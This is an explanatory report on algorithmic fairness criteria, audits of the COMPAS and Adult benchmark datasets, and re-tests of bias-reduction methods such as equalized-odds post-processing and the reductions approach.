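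The collection cannot include every possible group, because the people a classifier gets wrong also form a group, with an error rate of 100 percent. Even a limited collection can be huge, since 18 yes-or-no characteristics have 262,144 possible combinations. Kearns and colleagues proved that checking every group in such a collection is intractable in the worst case, but ordinary learning methods can often find the worst violations in practice. They tested this on the data about crime in American communities, treating 18 characteristics as protected, and trained classifiers with roughly equal false positive rates across a very large set of groups.

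*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) still recommends checking combinations of characteristics as well as single ones. It cites a later study by Kearns and colleagues in which common bias-reduction methods often met the standard for each characteristic but left substantial gaps for combinations.

### Multicalibration

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson et al., 2017) extended calibration in the same way. A score is multicalibrated if it is approximately calibrated for every group in a large collection.

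Suppose a population has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Black men and white women each have a 60 percent re-arrest rate, while Black women and white men each have a 20 percent rate. A tool that scores everyone 0.4 is calibrated for Black people, white people, men and women, because 40 percent of each are arrested again. But 0.4 is twice the actual rate for Black women. Multicalibration over the four combinations of race and sex would rule this score out.

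Checking the Broward County scores by race reveals almost no problems, but Corbett-Davies and Goel show that fewer than half of the women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60 percent of the men with the same score.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that a multicalibrated score exists for any collection of sufficiently large groups, and that it need be only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups. Such a score cannot cover every possible group, however. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2025 entry on algorithmic fairness, the philosopher Lily Hu argues that only a perfect score could do that. Hu concludes that a calibrated score does not mean the same thing for everyone who receives it, contrary to what defenders of calibration say.

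### Counterfactual fairness

Hardt and colleagues identified a more basic limit of their own approach. They described two situations that many people would judge differently. In one, the most accurate score adjusts each person's rating according to race. In the other, the score uses only wealth, which is correlated with race and directly affects whether people repay loans. They then chose numbers that gave group, score and outcome exactly the same joint distribution in both situations. No metric in the three families can distinguish the two situations, because they all depend only on that distribution.

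Distinguishing them requires assumptions about causes. In 2017 Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed counterfactual fairness, which they illustrated with data on American law students. It asks what the decision would have been if the same person had belonged to another group. In the strictest version that Mitchell and colleagues list, d(a) is the decision a person would receive as a member of group a, and fairness requires

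d(a) = d(a′)

for every person and every pair of groups. The comparison also changes whatever group membership would have caused. Suppose an employer hires only graduates and never looks at race, and discrimination kept a Black applicant out of college. If the applicant would have had a degree and got the job as a white person, the rule is counterfactually unfair. Predictive parity could still hold, because Black and white graduates might do the job equally well.

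Some people consider it fair to hire based on education even if race affects who gets an education. Later definitions therefore treat only certain causal paths from race to the decision as unfair. Under a definition that rules out only a direct effect of race, the first of Hardt and colleagues' two scores would be unfair and the second would be fair.

Causal definitions can draw these distinctions only if the causal model is right, and datasets like Adult and COMPAS do not supply one. Researchers also disagree about whether "if this person had been white" has a definite meaning. Some prefer narrower questions that an experiment could answer, such as what would happen if the name on a job application were different. More recently, Plečko and Bareinboim's *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2024) used counterfactuals to define the legal concepts of disparate treatment and disparate impact.

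### In what sense the classification is right

The classification is complete in a limited logical sense. With only a group, a score and an outcome, group membership can be independent of either the score or the outcome, with or without holding the other fixed, which gives four conditions. One of these, Y ⊥ A, means that base rates are equal across groups. It does not involve the score, so the other three conditions define the families.

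The families do not cover every definition of fairness. Thorndike's 1971 criterion, which ties selection rates to success rates, belongs to none of them, and neither does a similar one that the philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed in 2022. Eva's criterion requires differences in average scores to match differences in base rates.

Which family to use depends partly on facts outside the data, so the classification cannot settle that choice either. Separation and sufficiency both treat the recorded outcome as the truth, which is doubtful when that outcome is an arrest. Mitchell and colleagues note that someone who believes all group differences in the outcome are measurement errors has a reason to prefer independence.

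### The objection from risk distributions

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that error rates are poor measures of fairness because they depend on how risk is distributed within each group. Suppose the scores in the first section's invented example are each person's true risk. Then 60 of the 100 people in group A and 20 of the 100 in group B have a 60 percent chance of re-arrest, and everyone else has a 10 percent chance. A cutoff of 50 percent treats equally risky people identically, but the false positive rates are 40 percent in group A and 10 percent in group B.

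Equalising these rates would mean treating equally risky people differently. To bring group A's rate down to 10 percent, a court would have to release 45 of the group's 60 high-risk members while still detaining every high-risk member of group B. To bring group B's rate up to 40 percent, it would have to detain about 27 people whose risk is only 10 percent. Corbett-Davies and Goel generally prefer a single risk threshold for everyone, based on the most accurate estimates available.

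The problem, known as infra-marginality, also arises outside COMPAS. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) cites research that found it in police stops in North Carolina. In one test on artificial data, *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) found that imposing a group metric raised both classification error and infra-marginality by 8 to 10 percent.

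One reply is that "true risk" is not a fixed property of a person. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an estimate depends on which characteristics the designer measured, so one person can look riskier than another under one set and safer under a different set. Suppose better records show that group A's 60 high-risk members are really 40 people with an 80 percent risk and 20 with a 20 percent risk. The same cutoff now flags only the 40, and group A's false positive rate falls from 40 to 13 percent, although nobody's behaviour has changed. Much of the original gap came from characteristics the tool's designers had not measured.

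Hardt and colleagues thought it useful to require equal error rates across groups, a condition they called equalized odds, because it gives lenders a reason to collect better data. Without this requirement, a lender that predicts poorly for a minority can leave the group's creditworthy members without loans at little cost to itself. Under equalized odds, the lender bears more of the cost. Hardt and colleagues claimed only that unequal error rates deserve investigation, not that they prove unfairness.

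Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a single threshold is only a starting point. Using one assumes that an error does equal harm to everyone, and they accept that different thresholds could be justified if, for example, detention did more harm to Black defendants. They also repeat the 2017 paper's warning that a calibrated score can still discriminate. A bank could produce such a score by rating applicants on neighbourhood alone, if applicants of different races defaulted at similar rates within each neighbourhood.

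### The objection that metrics leave out the social setting

In 2019 Andrew Selbst and colleagues objected that fairness research often treats the algorithm as the whole system and leaves out the people and institutions that determine what it does. For instance, a metric calculated from scores and outcomes cannot measure whether judges follow the scores.

Mitchell and colleagues list several choices made before any metric applies. Police decide who enters the data by making arrests. Courts set the options, and a tool that chooses only between jail and release leaves out text-message reminders of court dates or help with childcare. A tool could satisfy every metric in the first table even if all the available options were bad. How courts use the scores matters too, and *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) notes that the risk of unfairness is quite different when they use them to select low-risk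 people for automatic release.

Narayanan, who co-wrote the textbook, has since criticised the whole approach. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2026), he argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes", and that researchers should study harms where organisations use these systems.

Mitchell and colleagues accept much of this criticism but still defend the metrics. Formal definitions require people to state their assumptions, including what they treat as fixed. If no adjustment to a tool can meet two reasonable standards at once, that is evidence that a better tool will not be enough. Abandoning algorithms would not remove the conflicts either, since human judges face them too.

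### Present use

The metrics are now standard in fairness software. Fairlearn includes functions for statistical parity and equalized odds, and one package for the statistical language R offers eleven parity measures and modified copies of the COMPAS and German Credit data. A user can calculate them all in minutes but still has to choose between them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry calls predictive parity and equalized odds the most prominent statistical measures. It also says that the field "has a hole at its very center" because researchers rarely explain what they think fairness requires. The entry wrongly defines the false positive rate by dividing by the number of people predicted to have the trait instead of the number who do not have it. ProPublica made the same mistake in its reply to Northpointe. Using the wrong denominator on the COMPAS data reverses the direction of the disparity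 that started the debate.

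## What audits from 2019 to 2021 found wrong with both datasets

Most researchers used Adult and the COMPAS data without checking how the files were assembled. The first close checks came out between 2019 and 2021, after hundreds of papers had used the two datasets. The defects affect some results more than others. One mistake in the COMPAS data inflates the share of defendants with a new arrest by a quarter but does not change the racial gap in false positive rates that ProPublica found.

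### A two-year rule for only some defendants

ProPublica had criminal records through April 1, 2016, so it could follow people for two full years only if they were scored by April 1, 2014. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted defendants by scoring date and found 998 people in the two-year file who were scored after that date, all of whom had a new arrest.

The cause was ProPublica's selection rule, which kept anyone with at least two years of follow-up and anyone arrested again within two years, even if their follow-up was shorter. For example, the rule kept a defendant scored in September 2014 and arrested again in January 2015, but excluded one scored the same month who had no new arrest by April 2016, because that follow-up was shorter than two years. Among people in the file, between 35 and 38 percent of those scored in each quarter up to March 2014 had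 a new arrest, compared with 99 or 100 percent in the later quarters.

Removing the 998 people leaves 6,216 and lowers the base rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. ProPublica's file therefore had 44 percent too many people with a new arrest within two years, or 40 percent too many if arrests after the two-year mark count as well. Barenstein also ran a survival analysis, which uses each person's data for as long as the records cover them. The estimated two-year rearrest rate was 34 percent in a fuller set of 10,331 defendants, 37 percent in the corrected file and 46 percent in ProPublica's.

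### Why the error rates hardly move

| | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, new arrest | 2,035 | 1,412 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 1,282 | 1,282 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 1,216 | 841 |
| Low risk, no new arrest | 2,681 | 2,681 |
| Base rate | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| False positive rate | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| False negative rate | 37.4% | 37.3% |
| Positive predictive value | 61.4% | 52.4% |

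The mistake added only people with a new arrest, so it does not change the false positive rate, which is calculated from people without one. The false negative rate also stays nearly the same, because COMPAS had rated 62 percent of the 998 extra people as higher risk, against 63 percent of the other people with a new arrest.

Positive predictive value mixes people with and without a new arrest, so it depends on the base rate. If p is the base rate, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate, then

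PPV = p × TPR ÷ [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR].

With a true positive rate of 0.626 and a false positive rate of 0.323, a base rate of 0.451 gives a positive predictive value of 0.282 ÷ (0.282 + 0.177), or 0.61. A base rate of 0.362 gives 0.227 ÷ (0.227 + 0.206), or 0.52. Both results match Barenstein's tables.

### Which claims about COMPAS this damages

The correction has the same effect within each race.

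| | Black, ProPublica's file | Black, corrected | White, ProPublica's file | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51.4% | 42.8% | 39.4% | 30.2% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 54.6% | 59.1% | 48.6% |

ProPublica's main finding still holds after the correction. Northpointe's defence is weaker, because the gap in positive predictive value grows from 4 to 6 points and the rating is less reliable for everyone than it first appeared. In the corrected file, slightly more than half of the white defendants COMPAS rated higher risk had no new arrest. Northpointe and Flores et al. both used ProPublica's data without noticing the mistake.

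By Chouldechova's identity, if positive predictive values and false negative rates were equal across races, the false positive rates would now have to differ by a factor of 1.73 instead of 1.63.

The published re-arrest rates are too high at every score. Barenstein used corrected data to redraw charts from Chouldechova, from Corbett-Davies and colleagues, and from Corbett-Davies and Goel. The comparisons between races and between sexes looked much the same, but all the re-arrest rates fell. The score at which people with a new arrest begin to outnumber those without one rose from about 5 to about 7. The *Washington Post* therefore overestimated the share of defendants with a score of 7 who reoffended, which it put at about 60 percent, but its finding that the rates were similar for both races still holds. A new classifier trained on the uncorrected file will also tend to overstate risk. The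 version with 6,172 rows has the same problem, because its extra filters do not check how long ProPublica could observe each person.

### What the criminal records leave out

Barenstein corrected only the cutoff but listed other faults. ProPublica itself found that it had matched scores to the wrong court records in 3.75 percent of a random sample of 400 cases. ProPublica also dropped the last 756 people on its list without giving a reason. It calculated ages as of April 2016, so defendants appear older than they were when COMPAS scored them. An arrest in another state might not appear in the data.

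In 2018, Rudin, Wang and Coker rebuilt the data from ProPublica's original database to work out how Northpointe calculates its scores. According to Barenstein, they found some people with many earlier offences and low scores, and others with high scores, no earlier offences and a nonviolent current charge. They suspected that ProPublica's data lacked part of the second group's criminal history. ProPublica's file also has no column for most of the more than 130 questions in the COMPAS questionnaire.

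These gaps matter for ProPublica's regression, which could adjust only for the history and characteristics in the file. If the missing information differs by race, it may partly explain why Black defendants appeared 45 percent more likely to get a medium or high score. ProPublica did not adjust the false positive and false negative rates for criminal history, so gaps in the histories do not affect them.

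### Arrests in place of offences

Even a two-year file with no errors would record arrests rather than the crimes courts want to know about. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), written by a group that includes computer scientists and criminal justice researchers, lists this label bias among the main reasons not to treat such data as the truth. Nobody can observe all crime, and the chance of arrest depends on where police patrol and whom they stop. Some researchers have proposed violent crime as an exception, but the paper cites work in which Fogliato and others found that arrest rates for violent offences also vary with race.

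An invented example shows how label bias changes the usual ratios. Two groups each have 100 people, 40 of whom commit a new offence. In each group, a tool flags 32 of the 40 who reoffend and 12 of the 60 who don't. Police arrest 75 percent of the reoffenders in group A and 50 percent in group B, and within each group the arrest rate is the same whether or not the tool flagged them.

| | Truth, both groups | Arrest data, group A | Arrest data, group B |
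|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 12 of 60 = 20% | 20 of 70 = 29% | 28 of 80 = 35% |
| False negative rate | 8 of 40 = 20% | 6 of 30 = 20% | 4 of 20 = 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 32 of 44 = 73% | 24 of 44 = 55% | 16 of 44 = 36% |

The tool performs identically in both groups, but when checked against arrests, it appears to violate both predictive parity and error rate balance. Unlike the cutoff mistake, label bias distorts the false positive rate. Perhaps surprisingly, the group that police watch more closely has the lower measured rate. If police in Broward County were more likely to catch Black offenders than white ones, and nothing else was wrong, ProPublica would have understated the true gap in false positive rates.

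Real arrests can also mislead because police arrest some innocent people, and because offenders with high scores may be more or less likely to get caught than those with low scores. Correcting for these errors would require an independent record of offences. Some criminologists get more accurate measurements by asking people directly about crimes they have committed. Another approach is to repeat an analysis under different assumptions about the amount of label bias and see whether the conclusion changes. Bao and colleagues also cite a study showing that enforcing fairness on labels with group-dependent errors can reduce both accuracy and fairness, as measured against the true labels.

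Many of the inputs have the same weakness, because they count earlier arrests. Bao and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson, a legal scholar and former public defender in New Orleans. She recalled that three past arrests suggested something serious about a white man there but meant little for a Black man, because police arrested Black men all the time for trivial things. The race column also has problems, because it lists Hispanic as a race, while official American statistics treat it as an ethnicity.

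### What the COMPAS data cannot support

ProPublica followed defendants for two years, but a pretrial score covers only the period until the case closes, and an arrest after that calls for a new assessment. The data also describe mainly people whom courts released, because people in jail cannot be arrested again outside it. If courts tended to detain defendants with high scores, the data include too few of them to judge how well high scores predict. This is a problem for any estimate of what would happen if courts released different people, such as Corbett-Davies and colleagues' estimate of how much violent crime each detention policy would allow.

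Bao and colleagues object more broadly to using results on the COMPAS data to make claims about courts. A method that halves a gap in error rates on the data may not do the same in court, because judges decide what to do with a score, and studies have found that many ignore the recommendations. Some studies suggest that judges depart from them more often for Black defendants. The meaning of "high risk" also varies between pretrial tools, with the predicted chance of re-arrest for people given that label ranging from 10 to 42 percent.

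Some experiments are so detached from the criminal justice setting that they misjudge which outcomes benefit defendants. One of Bao's co-authors had several times reviewed papers that treated a high-risk prediction as the outcome defendants want, because the dataset codes re-arrest as the "positive" label. Other papers count "granted bail" as a favourable decision, although many defendants cannot afford bail and stay in jail.

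Bao and colleagues attribute such mistakes partly to how computer science conferences work. Authors sometimes have less than a week to add an experiment that reviewers ask for, and reviewers may reject a paper that leaves out a standard dataset. Bao and colleagues advise researchers to stop using criminal justice data as a general benchmark and to use well-designed simulations instead. A simulation solves the label problem because its designer knows who really offended, but the designer also chooses how much bias to include, so readers may again suspect that the data was made up to fit the algorithm. The advice still allows research on criminal justice itself, ideally with people who know how a court produced its records.

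### Rebuilding Adult from the census files

Ding and colleagues identified Adult's source, the 1994 supplement of the Current Population Survey, through the documentation of a related file that Kohavi also helped create. Adult's own documentation named none of the survey's variables, so they had to match the dataset's 15 columns to variables from among more than 400 candidates.

Ding and colleagues matched Adult to the survey one column at a time. For each candidate column in the survey, they translated its codes into Adult's and checked whether every row in Adult still had an exact counterpart in the survey on that column and all the columns already matched. Thirteen columns passed. Country of birth passed only after they recoded Russia and Guyana as "unknown", and they could not explain why this was necessary. The column called "fnlwgt" had no exact match. It contains a weight that the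 Census Bureau calculates to make the sample representative, so it does not describe the person.

The rebuilt file has 49,531 rows, 689 more than Adult, probably because Adult's creators had used the missing weight to exclude some people. It gives each person's income in dollars, so researchers could move the income threshold and see how their results changed.

### What the $50,000 threshold does

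The $50,000 threshold is nearly twice the median American income in 1994, which was $26,000. About 24 percent of all people earned more than the threshold, but only about 12 percent of Black people and 11 percent of women did.

One effect is that models seem to work best for disadvantaged groups. An ordinary logistic regression correctly classifies 85 percent of all people in Adult, but 91.4 percent of Black people and 92.7 percent of women. Ding and colleagues point out that this is unusual, since models often do worse on such groups. Accuracy for women is high because a rule that predicts a low income for every woman is already right about 89 percent of the time. The model improves on that rule by less than 4 points, compared with an improvement of about 9 points for the whole file.

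Ding and colleagues then varied the threshold from $6,000 to about $70,000. At each value they trained a model and applied three well-known bias-reduction methods to produce statistical parity between men and women. Achieving parity reduced accuracy much more at thresholds near $25,000 than at thresholds near $50,000.

Part of the reason is that giving everybody the same prediction always achieves parity. With the income threshold at $50,000, doing this is right 76 percent of the time. The best model in the experiment reached about 86 percent, so a sensible method need never lose more than about 10 points of accuracy. With the threshold near the median, giving everybody the same prediction is right only about half the time, so a method can lose far more. Kamiran and Calders found that a method could remove most of the gap on Adult for less than 2 points of accuracy. This is correct for the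 file they used, but it is poor evidence that fairness generally requires only a small loss of accuracy.

The income threshold also changed how the criteria relate to each other. When one method enforced statistical parity, the gap in true positive rates between men and women grew steadily as the threshold rose. At high thresholds, so few people earned above the cutoff that estimates of this gap became very uncertain, and it was hard to tell which method did better.

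### The replacement datasets

Ding and colleagues offered new datasets from the American Community Survey, a legally mandatory survey that the Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year. Their software package, folktables, sets up five prediction tasks. The table shows the accuracy of always guessing the more common answer and of a strong standard model that combines many decision trees.

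| Task | What the model predicts | Guessing | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Income above $50,000 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Public health insurance, for people under 65 on low incomes | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| ACSMobility | Same address a year ago, for young adults | 73.6% | 75.7% |
| ACSEmployment | Having a job | 56.7% | 78.5% |
| ACSTravelTime | Commute longer than 20 minutes | 56.3% | 65.0% |

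Each task comes in 255 versions, one for each year from 2014 to 2018 in each state and Puerto Rico, so researchers can check whether a comparison of methods holds from place to place. The new data are more recent and better documented than Adult, and users can set their own income threshold instead of relying on a fixed one. But the data still cover only the United States and, like Adult, describe survey respondents, not applicants. Ding and colleagues present them as material for testing methods and do not claim to study discrimination in any real decision.

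### One name, many datasets

Researchers' careless handling of the data adds to the defects in the files. Simson and colleagues examined 69 publications that used the COMPAS data and could determine how 59 of them treated the race column, finding eight different approaches. The most common, in 35 publications, was to keep only Black and white defendants. Thirteen compared white defendants with everyone else, and five compared Black defendants with everyone else. One publication kept all six categories, and it was the only one to keep Asian or Native American defendants as separate groups.

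These choices change the results. In ProPublica's counts, the gap in false positive rates is 21 points between Black and white defendants, 23 points between Black defendants and everyone else, and 14 points between white defendants and everyone else. Two papers could both correctly report "the racial gap on COMPAS" and differ by 9 points.

Readers often cannot tell which option a paper used. Of 262 prediction experiments on COMPAS and other datasets, 16 percent were reported with too little information to identify the outcome the model predicted. Half did not state the input columns or left them unclear. Code was available for 39 percent of the 280 dataset uses in the study.

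Simson and colleagues tested how much such differences matter on another popular dataset, which records a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing. Nine papers had used it in seven different ways. For each of the seven versions, they ranked 13 models by predictive performance and then by how closely they equalised error rates. The performance rankings agreed fairly well across versions, with an average correlation of 0.75. The average correlation between the fairness rankings was only 0.04, so a model's fairness rank in one version was almost no help in predicting its rank in another. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because some versions protect age and others marital status or occupation, and a model can be fair on one attribute and unfair on another. The figure may differ for Adult and COMPAS, but the result is a reason to distrust fairness rankings from a single version of any dataset.

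### Use after the audits

Researchers kept using both datasets, some of them reluctantly. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) acknowledges problems with Adult, the COMPAS data and German Credit, but includes them as the field's de facto benchmark and adds three of the folktables tasks. Simson and colleagues also found much the same habits in papers from 2023 as before, except that the use of folktables had spread quickly.

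In *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (December 2025), Xiao, Xue and colleagues tested a new bias-reduction method on five datasets, including Adult and COMPAS. They wrote that these benchmarks "do not require additional pre-processing or cleaning". Their COMPAS file has 7,214 rows, and 54.9 percent of the people in it have no new arrest. Those are the figures for ProPublica's uncorrected file, which Barenstein had audited six years earlier.

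The mistake directly affects this method, which changes the recorded group of some people with the favourable label until group and label are no longer correlated. In ProPublica's file, if applied to Black and white defendants, the method would recode as Black about 380 white defendants who had no new arrest. In the corrected file, it would recode about 420.

In the results of Xiao and colleagues, four of the six models classify 65 to 68 percent of COMPAS defendants correctly, and the other two classify 81 or 82 percent correctly. On a dataset about credit card defaults, those two models fall to 67 percent, while the other four reach 80 to 82 percent. The two models' results for the two datasets appear to have been swapped.

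*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used Adult and the 6,172-row version of COMPAS to compare older bias-reduction methods with ones that rely on large language models, and called the datasets "well-established benchmarks". A few months later, *Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) tested methods on artificial data generated to protect people's privacy. It started from Adult and a 5,050-row COMPAS file, and added simulated data and ACSIncome for Utah, with the income threshold set at the state's median. Within about eight months, three papers used the name "COMPAS" for files of three different sizes.

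The table below lists the main defects and the results each one affects.

| Defect | Results damaged | Results untouched |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS data: two-year cutoff applied only to people without a new arrest | Base rates, positive predictive values, re-arrest rates at each score | False positive rates; false negative rates, almost entirely; Chouldechova's identity |
| COMPAS data: arrests stand in for offences | Error rates, predictive values and calibration, when read as facts about crime | Shares of each group flagged; statements about arrests; the impossibility theorem |
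| COMPAS data: incomplete criminal histories | ProPublica's regression; classifiers that use earlier offences | Error rates of the COMPAS scores |
| COMPAS data: few outcomes for detained people | Estimates of what other release policies would do | Descriptions of the people in the file |
| Adult: $50,000 threshold | Size of gaps between groups, accuracy by group, cost of closing gaps | The reweighing formula; the fairness definitions |
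| Both: labels and columns unrelated to any actual decision about the method's use | Claims that a method reduces discrimination in courts or hiring | Demonstrations that a method runs and shrinks a gap on the given data |
| COMPAS data: differing, often undocumented treatment of race | Comparisons of figures from different papers | Comparisons within one paper, for the version it used |

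## Which experimental findings survived re-testing on other data, 2018 to 2026

Experiments on Adult and the COMPAS data popularized three claims: that some bias-reduction methods work better than others, that making predictions fairer makes them less accurate, and that very simple rules predict re-arrest as well as COMPAS. Researchers have since tested all three on other data. The first claim mostly failed, the second held under certain conditions, and the third held, although nobody has compared simple rules with COMPAS itself on the same scale outside Broward County.

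### Equalized odds post-processing, step by step

Bias-reduction methods differ in when they act. Pre-processing changes the training data, as reweighing does. In-processing changes how the model learns, and post-processing changes only how a finished model's scores become decisions. In 2016, Hardt and colleagues introduced equalized odds together with the best-known post-processing method, which has four steps.

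1. Train the most accurate model possible, ignoring fairness.
2. For each group, work out the false positive rate and true positive rate that every possible cutoff would produce. On a graph, these pairs form the group's ROC curve.
3. Add the pairs that become possible if the tool chooses at random between two cutoffs.
4. Among the pairs that every group can reach, pick the one with the lowest total cost of errors.

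In the first section's invented example, each person scored 0.1 or 0.6, and a cutoff of 0.5 gave very unequal error rates. If a missed re-arrest is twice as bad as a wrong flag, the best rates that both groups can share are a false positive rate of 31 percent and a true positive rate of 69 percent. To reach these rates, the tool flags 10 of every 13 people in group A who score 0.6, chosen at random. In group B, it flags everyone who scores 0.6 and 3 of every 13 people who score 0.1.

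| | Group A, before | Group A, after | Group B, before | Group B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 60 | 46 | 20 | 38 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 31% | 10% | 31% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 31% | 40% | 31% |
| Wrong predictions | 28 | 31 | 16 | 31 |

The error rates are now equal, but the total number of wrong predictions has risen from 44 to about 62. The increase is this large because the example has only two scores. Real scores take many values, so a designer can move the cutoffs in small steps. The designer can also allow a small gap in error rates. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) gives an example in which allowing a gap of 5 percentage points removes the need for random decisions.

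### The reductions approach, step by step

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the main in-processing alternative. It reduces fair classification to cost-sensitive classification, an older problem in which some mistakes are penalized more heavily than others, so that tools built for the older problem can solve the new one.

1. Write the fairness criterion as a list of limits. For statistical parity, one limit might be that the share of women selected is at most 1 point below the overall share.
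2. Give each limit k a weight λₖ, and train a classifier to minimise error + Σ λₖ × (violation of limit k).
3. Check which limit the classifier violates most, and raise that weight.
4. Repeat many times. The final classifier makes each decision by picking one of the trained classifiers at random.

If a woman in Adult has a 40 percent chance of a high income, an ordinary classifier predicts a low income for her, because that prediction is wrong 40 percent of the time and the alternative is wrong 60 percent of the time. Suppose the classifier has been selecting too few women, and the weights now subtract 0.3 from the penalty for predicting a high income for a woman. The penalties become 0.4 for "low" and 0.3 for "high", so the prediction changes to "high". This has the same effect as lowering the cutoff for women from 50 to 35 percent. The reductions approach therefore does much the same thing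 as post-processing when a model knows each person's group and estimates probabilities well.

The random mixture in step 4 makes the problem convex, as *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) explains, so the procedure cannot get stuck on a solution that is only locally best. Users who don't want random decisions can choose a second version, grid search, which *FIFA* (2022) describes as producing a deterministic classifier. Users set how large a violation to allow, but *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on bias-reduction methods, warns that the gap between two groups can be up to twice that setting.

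### Rankings that change with the split

Researchers usually test a method by dividing a dataset at random, training on one part and testing on the other. In *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) compared methods on several standard datasets and varied this split. They found that the results were sensitive to the split and concluded that the methods might be more brittle than previously thought. They also found that many fairness measures correlate strongly with one another, so a method that does well on several measures has not necessarily passed several independent tests.

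If a third of the Black and white defendants in ProPublica's data form the test set, it includes about 600 Black and 500 white defendants who had no new arrest. The gap between the two groups' false positive rates then has a standard error (the typical size of chance variation) of almost 3 percentage points. If one method looks 3 points fairer than another on a single split, the difference may be due to chance.

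How researchers prepare the data also matters. Simson and colleagues ran the methods from Friedler's comparison on their seven versions of the Portuguese bank data. The fairness rankings were unstable for these methods, as they had been for ordinary models.

### The same methods in different states and years

Ding and colleagues used their new census datasets to test one method of each type on predicting incomes above $50,000: Zemel and colleagues' pre-processing method, the reductions approach and post-processing. They used all three to seek statistical parity between Black and white people.

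Results varied widely by state. Zemel's method cut the gap by 10 percent in some states and hardly at all in others. Post-processing reduced accuracy by less than 1 percent in some states and by close to 5 percent in others. A test of either method in a single state could have produced almost any of these results.

Models also transferred poorly between states. When Ding and colleagues adjusted a model to achieve parity in one state and applied it in the other 49, both its accuracy and the gap between groups changed unpredictably. Differences between years had much less effect. Models trained on national data from 2014 became slightly less accurate on each later year up to 2018, but the gap stayed almost constant, with or without a bias-reduction method.

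They also compared a single national model with separate models for each state. The table shows the results for the country as a whole. The gap is the percentage of white people predicted to have a high income minus the percentage of Black people predicted to have one.

| | National model: accuracy | National model: gap | State models: accuracy | State models: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias-reduction method | 81.7% | 17.7 points | 82.8% | 16.9 points |
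| Zemel's method | 78.7% | 16.6 points | 79.4% | 14.0 points |
| Post-processing | 79.2% | 0.3 points | 80.2% | −0.6 points |

Post-processing did better than Zemel's method on both measures. Ding and colleagues conjectured that no method would beat post-processing applied to the best available model on any of their datasets. They based this on a theorem by Hardt and colleagues, which shows that if a model's scores are close to the best possible predictions, adjusting the cutoffs is close to the best way to equalise error rates.

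### Comparing methods on equal terms

Cruz and Hardt tested this conjecture for equalized odds. They identified two mistakes that could explain why hundreds of papers had claimed to improve on post-processing. Some comparisons gave the new method a better underlying model. Others allowed the new method to leave a small gap in error rates between groups but required post-processing to remove the gap completely, which is harder.

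Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new method reaches 80 percent accuracy with a gap of 5 points, while a post-processed model reaches 78 percent with no gap. The new method's higher accuracy could come from a better way of reducing bias, from better scores, or just from the larger gap it is allowed. To find out which, Cruz and Hardt "unprocess" the new method's model by keeping its scores but choosing the cutoffs for each group that give the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. If this yields 82 percent, the underlying scores were good. They can then post-process the same scores to a gap of exactly 5 points and compare the result with the original 80 percent.

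They applied this to 20 combinations of learning method and bias-reduction method, with 50 settings of each, so they trained 1,000 models per dataset. They used the five census tasks from Ding and colleagues, with four racial groups, and an American survey of medical spending. Including variations, they trained about 11,000 models. They left out the COMPAS data because of the defects audits had found.

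On every dataset, post-processing the single most accurate model matched or beat all the other models at every size of gap, within the margin of error. It also took little computing time, whereas the main version of the reductions approach took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model it was built on.

The other methods sometimes produced better predictions, but they did not offer a better way to trade accuracy for fairness. In three of the five census tasks, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a bias-reduction method, although Cruz and Hardt then discarded that model's cutoffs and set their own.

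Hardt helped to invent post-processing and co-wrote the paper that contains the conjecture, so he had a stake in the outcome. However, the test lets each rival method use its own scores, and the code is public. The more important limit is that Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text. Standard models probably come close to the best possible predictions from a table of census answers, but they may not do so for those other kinds of data. Mathematicians have also constructed cases in which post-processing is far from optimal.

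### The FairGround comparison

The widest test so far used FairGround, a collection of 44 datasets that Simson and colleagues published in 2025. They combined each dataset with different protected characteristics to get 136 scenarios, then ran seven bias-reduction methods and an ordinary logistic regression five times on each scenario, producing 5,440 models in all.

No method was consistently best. Zemel's method, grid search and adversarial debiasing often ranked well, but their rankings varied considerably between scenarios. Adversarial debiasing trains a model alongside a second one, which is trained to predict each person's group from the first model's predictions. Zemel's method sometimes failed to produce a usable model. Many of the methods' effects on measures of fairness or accuracy were no larger than 0.01.

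Simson and colleagues then looked for characteristics of the data that predict how well a method works. One characteristic mattered for all seven methods, which was how easily a model could guess a person's group from the other columns. Differences in base rates mattered a lot for some methods and very little for others. A ranking of methods on Adult therefore partly reflects how strongly sex is related to occupation and marital status in that dataset.

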